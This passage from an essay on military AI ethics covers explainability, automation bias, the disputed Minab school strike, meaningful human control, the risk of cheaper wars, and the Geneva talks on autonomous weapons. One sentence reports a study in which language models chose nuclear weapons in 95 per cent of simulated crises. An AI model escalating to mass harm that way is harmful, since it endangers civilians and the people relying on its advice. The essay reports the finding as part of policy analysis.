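Many people ask for explainable AI, meaning systems whose workings people can understand, predict and retrace. Syse and Cook think full explainability for users is unrealistic, and point out that drivers cannot explain everything in their cars either. They ask instead for predictable input and output, with testing rigorous enough to give high confidence that a given input will produce a reliable result. They add that commanders should keep monitoring the results in case it does not.

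How closely people can monitor a system depends on the time available. When software nominates a tank or a command post as a target, Syse and Cook presume that human targeteers can examine the nomination and disagree. A hypersonic missile leaves no time for that, so a ship's crew must rely on Aegis in autonomous mode for lack of a good alternative. The commander then exercises control mainly by knowing how the system works before switching it on and being able to explain its use later.

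Wood (2024) similarly argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations mostly help the people who design and repair AI systems, while users in combat need to predict what a system will do. Explanations can even mislead. Wood describes an image classifier that marked which parts of a photograph of a dog had influenced it. The marks for "Siberian husky" looked remarkably similar to the marks for "transverse flute", so an operator who saw only one set might trust it. Wood would rather have soldiers train closely with the specific system they will use. His warning also applies to storytellers, since a clear and plausible story can create too much trust.

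The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* argues instead that explainability should become a priority again, and asks how well the law of war fits systems whose workings even their designers don't understand. Specifying who needs the explanation resolves part of this disagreement. A gunner may manage without one during an attack, but an investigator who wants to know why a missile hit a hospital needs more than the system's good test record.

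Testing is also better at catching one of the two failures of control in Syse's NTVA chapter than the other. Good tests may reveal in time that people have delegated too much power to a system, as the crew did with HAL 9000. Hostile input is harder to test for, because the enemy will look for something the testers missed. Syse adds that accidents, carelessness and ordinary software faults can have similar effects. He compares the user to a hotel receptionist who can do nothing about a frozen computer until a specialist comes, but the crew of a ship under attack may not have time to wait.

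### Software that only recommends

Reichberg and Syse argued in 2024 that decision-support systems bring problems of their own: overfitting, classification errors, information overload, automation bias and automation complacency. A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training data. If most of the fighters in its training pictures drove white pickups, it may treat white pickups as a sign of a fighter.

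Even an accurate system can make surprisingly many classification errors. In an example invented for this report, 100 of a district's 10,000 residents are fighters, and a classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of the fighters and 95 per cent of the civilians.

| | People in the district | Flagged as fighters | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Civilians | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
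| Total | 10,000 | 590 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 people on the list, about 16 per cent, are fighters. Civilians so outnumber fighters that even a small error rate puts many civilians on the list. Even a classifier that was right 99 per cent of the time would flag 99 fighters and 99 civilians.

The list also creates information overload. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each name, checking all 590 takes about 98 hours. At twenty seconds a name it takes just over three hours, but twenty seconds is hardly enough to find a mistake. Automation bias does most harm when checks are this short. The ICRC's *Transcending weapon systems* (2024) defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automated systems, and warns that opaque models can keep staff from finding and correcting errors. An analyst who has heard that the software is "95 per cent accurate" may easily assume that each name on the list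 is 95 per cent likely to be a fighter. Automation complacency is the related habit of no longer watching a system closely because it has usually worked.

Reichberg and Syse want users to report their experience in training back to the designers, who can then modify the system. This feedback would help with overfitting but not much with the arithmetic, which officers have to understand themselves.

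### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, killing at least 123 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in total and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The causes of the strike on the Iranian school are in dispute. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, reported that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed (Erfan 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven, Palantir's targeting software, had recommended the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault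 (Outlook India, September 2026, "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery"). The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

If Petraeus is right, there was a person in the loop, but that did not save the children. The case also weakens Syse and Cook's assumption that people will usually have time to check target nominations. According to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026), Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds on average, though many teams would have worked at once and some targets may have been ready beforehand. Unlike a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, the attacker in an opening bombardment can choose a slower pace.

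Predictable input and output would not have been enough either. Software that works exactly as it did in testing will still recommend a school as a target if its data describe the building as a military site. According to Bloomberg, much of the failure lay with the people who let the data go out of date and cut the staff who might have noticed. This fits Hovd's view that moral skill is more likely to fail among leaders. But until the Pentagon publishes its review, nobody outside it can say how much the software contributed.

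US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software that compares old images with new ones could well catch an error of this kind, but it could also give analysts another reason not to check for themselves. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) studied an earlier case, the first use of Maven in Somalia, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

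### What counts as meaningful control?

Minab also shows why "meaningful human control" is a vague standard. Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that most policy proposals rely on this phrase or on "appropriate human judgment" without specifying what people should do. Official wording also varies. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's call for clear human responsibility and appropriate judgment and care.

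Davidovic wants policies to state the purpose, type and target of human involvement. If the purpose is to catch errors, an analyst needs time and a source of information other than the software. If the purpose is to have somebody answer for the attack, a commander's signature might be enough, even when the commander could not have spotted the error. The signature alone could satisfy a policy that requires only a human in the loop.

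The objection applies to Syse and Cook, who explain control as room for moral judgment but do not say how much room is needed or at which stage. The virtues they discuss cannot make up for this omission, since even an officer as prudent as Petrov needs time and information to judge well.

Control may not require a human in the loop. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), Wood distinguishes systems that extend the user's will from systems onto which the user offloads it, and argues that even a weapon with nobody in the loop can extend the user's will. A commander who sends a well-tested weapon against radars in an empty desert may control the result better than an analyst who approves hundreds of named targets in an afternoon.

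### Judgment under time pressure

Another difficulty for Syse's approach is that virtue may fail when people have to hurry. Defenders of virtue ethics often say that good character lets a soldier see at once what to do, but Rebera and Wood call this a caricature. In easy cases a virtuous soldier can do this, but a well-trained soldier could apply a rule just as fast. In a real dilemma both soldiers need to deliberate, and they may not have time.

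They are more hopeful about soldiers who fight from a distance. In 2023 Ukrainian drones hunted a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, along his trenches until he came out, raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated to strike. Officers of their brigade briefly conferred, then ordered his capture, and a drone guided him to Ukrainian lines. The pilot who had first made contact said he felt sorry for Anitin, even though he was an enemy who had "killed our boys".

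The surrender shows that a person can feel compassion through a screen, but one case is not enough to establish how often drone pilots show mercy. Ukrainian pilots, who often work near the front, are also in far more danger than a pilot in Nevada. It helped, too, that the pilots could see one particular man, that they could wait, and that their officers were willing to change the plan.

Rebera and Wood conclude that armies should expect better decisions from soldiers who have such advantages. They also ask these soldiers to stay alert to the limits of their software and not to trust its output over the word of a comrade, especially a subordinate. A commander who wants such care has to leave time for it. In the invented district, that means allowing 98 hours to check the list or asking the software for a shorter one.

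## Does military AI make war more likely, and what rules does Syse want for it?

Reichberg and Syse's 2021 chapter also covers the decision to go to war. It describes pessimists who fear that AI will make it easier for leaders to go to war and give more of them the means for mass killing, and that competition will make them careless about safety.

### Cheaper wars and cheaper weapons

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2007 that leaders who expect to lose few soldiers will be more willing to go to war, so there will be more wars. A prime minister who sends robots abroad instead of a brigade mostly has to defend the expense, rather than face the families of dead soldiers. Asaro thought this mattered especially in democracies, where leaders must persuade a reluctant public and the number of soldiers expected to die is central to the argument.

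This assumes that the enemy cannot hit back. If both sides have cheap drones, the enemy may respond by attacking cities, and Reichberg and Syse report the fear that the losing side's civilians will be exposed to such attacks. Expecting fewer losses would also make every kind of war easier to start, including an intervention to stop a massacre. Asaro's argument therefore implies that there would be more wars, but not that more of them would be unjust. Still, governments often misjudge their own cause, so it is reasonable to expect that many would be unjust.

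The computer scientist Stuart Russell fears "scalable weapons of mass destruction". Ten thousand autonomous drones need only a warehouse and a few people to launch them, whereas the same number of riflemen need training, food and officers. According to the chapter, drone swarms could kill as many people as a nuclear explosion, and an attacker could build them without enriched uranium.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre warned that if states believe they are in a race, they will field unsafe systems and endanger themselves as well as their enemies. He now disputes that there is an arms race in spending. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he noted that AI makes up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget, and said the real competition is over whose organisations can adopt the technology. His warning still applies, because an army in a hurry to adopt a system can skip tests without spending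 more.

### Last resort and political temptation

Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, reply to the argument that autonomous weapons violate the conditions for going to war. One condition is proportionality, which here means the good a war does must justify all the harm it causes. Critics say the weapons will make wars look more proportionate and so more tempting. Blanchard and Taddeo answer that nobody can add up the effects of a series of future wars, each of which may change the next. They also think both sides confuse proportionality with precision, even though a war fought with precise weapons can still do more harm than its benefits justify.

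Blanchard and Taddeo reply that the principle of last resort is not itself a reason to object to the weapons. They argue that a government must try other reasonable means before it goes to war, however little it would lose by fighting. If it attacks without doing so, its leaders are at fault, whether they send robots or conscripts.

They are right about the principle, but this doesn't answer Asaro's prediction. Cheaper alcohol doesn't change the duty not to drive drunk, but it may still lead more people to do so. Legislators deciding whether to restrict a weapon have good reason to consider how leaders will probably use it. Blanchard and Taddeo, whose work the British Ministry of Defence funded, grant that the feared wars may happen and call the question empirical.

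They also discuss the Kosovo war of 1999, which supports the worry. NATO bombed from high altitude to protect its aircrews, which the philosopher Michael Walzer thought put too much of the risk on civilians. Critics also accused NATO of going to war before it had exhausted the alternatives. The case shows that a low-risk war can fail the test of last resort, but it doesn't show that NATO would have kept negotiating if its pilots had been in more danger.

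### Software that advises on going to war

AI could also affect the decision to go to war by advising leaders on whether they would win. Renic sees why this is attractive. Leaders have often overestimated their chances, and in 2022 Russian and Western experts widely expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. Software can process far more information than a cabinet and has no desire for revenge.

Renic doubts that it would help much, because "success" has no common measure. For Ukraine it could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A model trained on past wars would have to treat very different outcomes as the same. It would also tend to give more weight to things that can be counted, such as tanks and money, than to morale and luck. American officials made this mistake in Vietnam, where they relied on body counts and underestimated their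 enemy's will to fight.

Renic's most useful example is the 2011 NATO intervention in Libya. Software would surely have predicted, correctly, a quick military victory. But the country fell apart afterwards, and slave markets appeared on its coast. An accurate forecast of victory can still mislead a government that hasn't asked what will happen after it wins.

A fair objection to Renic's claim about numbers is that people made these mistakes without AI, and that a modern language model can discuss the aftermath of a war as readily as the balance of forces. The objection is less convincing against his main fear, that leaders will treat the decision as a technical problem and stop exercising the judgment it requires. This fear applies Syse's worry about de-skilling to heads of government.

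A lack of anger does not guarantee restraint either. In a King's College London study discussed in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time in simulated international crises. The result gives little reason to expect machines to be calm, though a simulation cannot show what a president would do with such advice.

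Renic also fears a bias towards action. Goalkeepers tend to dive at penalties when they would do better to stand still, and a system that keeps offering a government options for limited strikes may encourage a similar habit. He recommends leaving enough room in the process for people to deliberate, and testing for when they can no longer override the system. Most discussion of meaningful human control concerns the battlefield, and Renic wants to extend it to the decision whether to use force.

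### What Syse says about a ban

In the NTVA chapter, Syse writes that very few experts in international law would see much merit in a total ban on AI in warfare. His reasons are that such a ban looks completely unrealistic and would give up humanitarian benefits. Machines can take over dull, dirty and dangerous work, such as clearing mines and scouting, and can help soldiers identify targets more accurately.

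This is not an argument against banning LAWS, because a treaty could forbid machines to select and attack people but still allow them to clear mines. Morten Irgens, who started a Norwegian petition against lethal autonomous weapons in 2019, gave mine clearance as an example of the good that autonomous systems can do. Syse does not say in the Norwegian chapter whether states should ban LAWS. His 2023 article with Cook contains no recommendation either way, and he and Reichberg did not call for a ban in 2021.

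Syse wants regulation. He says that strict, predictable rules on types of weapon, along with military discipline, are essential to keeping war under control. He also thinks the world's future depends on international mechanisms for resolving conflicts over its most serious problems, including the misuse of AI. But war destroys the trust that governments need to build them. By this reasoning, the war in Ukraine makes rules for military AI harder to agree on just as armies are learning to use it.

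### Can fear produce restraint?

Syse and Cook believe that a de facto arms race has begun and that some participants may have little interest in a shared ethics of AI. They wrote in 2023 that China and Russia seemed less worried about constraints than the West, though they added that neglect of ethics was not confined to one side. The contrast has since become harder to defend. In January 2026, according to the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance".

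Syse and Cook argue that fear may be the best common motive for action, as it was with nuclear disarmament, because every rational government can see that the technology is dangerous. Rivals who fear the same outcome share an interest and can agree on limits. Syse and Cook hope for "a new San Francisco", after the city where governments founded the United Nations in 1945, with new rules and institutions able to enforce them. They admit that this seems unlikely at present.

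History partly supports them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* argues that fear of catastrophe helped win public backing for nuclear arms control, and that pressure from scientists and governments led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention also shows why Syse and Cook insist on enforcement. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it.

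The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, however. Fear helped to reduce the number of warheads but never led the nuclear powers to disarm. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, attributes the Cold War reductions to both reciprocity and the wish for stability. It also notes that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and that Russia later suspended its participation in New START. Nuclear war had not become less frightening in the meantime, so fear alone was evidently not enough to preserve the agreements.

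Military AI also makes rivals less likely to share a fear, as the superpowers did in the Cold War, when each knew that a nuclear war would probably destroy both. A government today may be much more afraid of its rival's autonomous weapons than of its own, and so want to build its own faster. Inspection is harder too. Inspectors can count missile silos by satellite, but if they find a drone set to ask for human approval, they cannot tell whether its owner will keep that setting in a war.

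The treaties against landmines and cluster bombs may be a better model for LAWS. Governments and campaigners built them largely on outrage at what the weapons did to civilians, and did not wait for the great powers. The drawback is that several of those powers never joined. Fear can also work against such treaties. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

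Syse and Cook's argument is strongest for the use of AI in nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says that regulation is falling behind, but finds a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in the decision to use nuclear weapons. Every government has the same nuclear disaster to fear, while many still see more advantage than danger in drones that target infantry.

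Another difficulty with the hope for a new San Francisco is that governments created the United Nations and the European Coal and Steel Community after the catastrophe of the Second World War, as Syse himself points out in the Norwegian chapter. He and Cook ask whether a vivid and accurate account of a future catastrophe could have the same effect, which is partly why they give storytellers so much importance.

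### The churches

The Church of Norway supports a preventive ban on LAWS, a question Syse leaves open. Den norske kirke's *Autonome våpensystemer* (2020), a case paper for the church's council on ecumenical and international relations, contains a draft statement calling on Norway to lead the work for such a ban and to allow no development or production of autonomous weapons on its territory. The council postponed the matter in November 2019 to get more background and time for discussion. It adopted the statement in March 2020, as Den norske kirke's *Eventuelle uttalelser* confirms, and its committee on international questions later proposed an updated version.

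The case paper includes Asaro's worry that fewer losses will lower the threshold for war. The draft statement also argues that war should end in some form of reconciliation, and that nobody can be reconciled with a robot. It adds that victims bear an even heavier burden if nobody can say who was responsible for a killing.

This argument is close to Syse's view that the proper aim of war is peaceful coexistence, but it does not clearly support a ban. People who have been shelled reconcile, if at all, with the people and governments that fired the shells. If AI is a tool, there are still people and governments using it. The argument is stronger if autonomous weapons make it impossible in practice to find out who used them. That would justify strict requirements to keep records and name a responsible commander, and a ban only if those requirements failed.

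It is also doubtful that a treaty would be "preventive". According to the case paper, the peace organisation Norges Fredslag counted more than 130 systems in 2018 that could already identify and engage targets without direct human control. Many of them were defensive, so a treaty would have to specify whether it covers a ship's air defences or only weapons that roam for long periods and adapt to their surroundings.

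The Holy See also called for a legally binding agreement on LAWS in December 2021, as Zengarini (2021) reported in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*. It said it was disappointed by how little progress the United Nations expert group had made towards negotiating one. It also wanted to promote peaceful uses of AI.

### The talks in Geneva

Five years later, governments had still not begun those negotiations. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 states parties and works by consensus, so a few states can block the rest. The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to consider what could form the basis of a future instrument, as Travers (2026) explained in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on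 autonomous weapons*, a report by Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a ban.

That was not enough for the conference to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The expert group will instead keep drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether they should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Even a binding text would fall short of what Syse and Cook want unless it included a way to enforce it.

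Norway's government was sceptical of full autonomy eight years before the Geneva conference. In June 2018 the foreign minister, Ine Eriksen Søreide, told parliament that Norway doubted whether anyone could develop fully autonomous weapons that would operate within international law. She said that any weapon nobody can use in accordance with humanitarian law must be considered already prohibited. Yet Norway was not among the 28 states that supported a ban in 2019. Søreide's answer does not rule out an autonomous weapon that complies with the law, while the church's statement would forbid even that. Her 2018 answer also does not settle whether Norway now wants a binding treaty.
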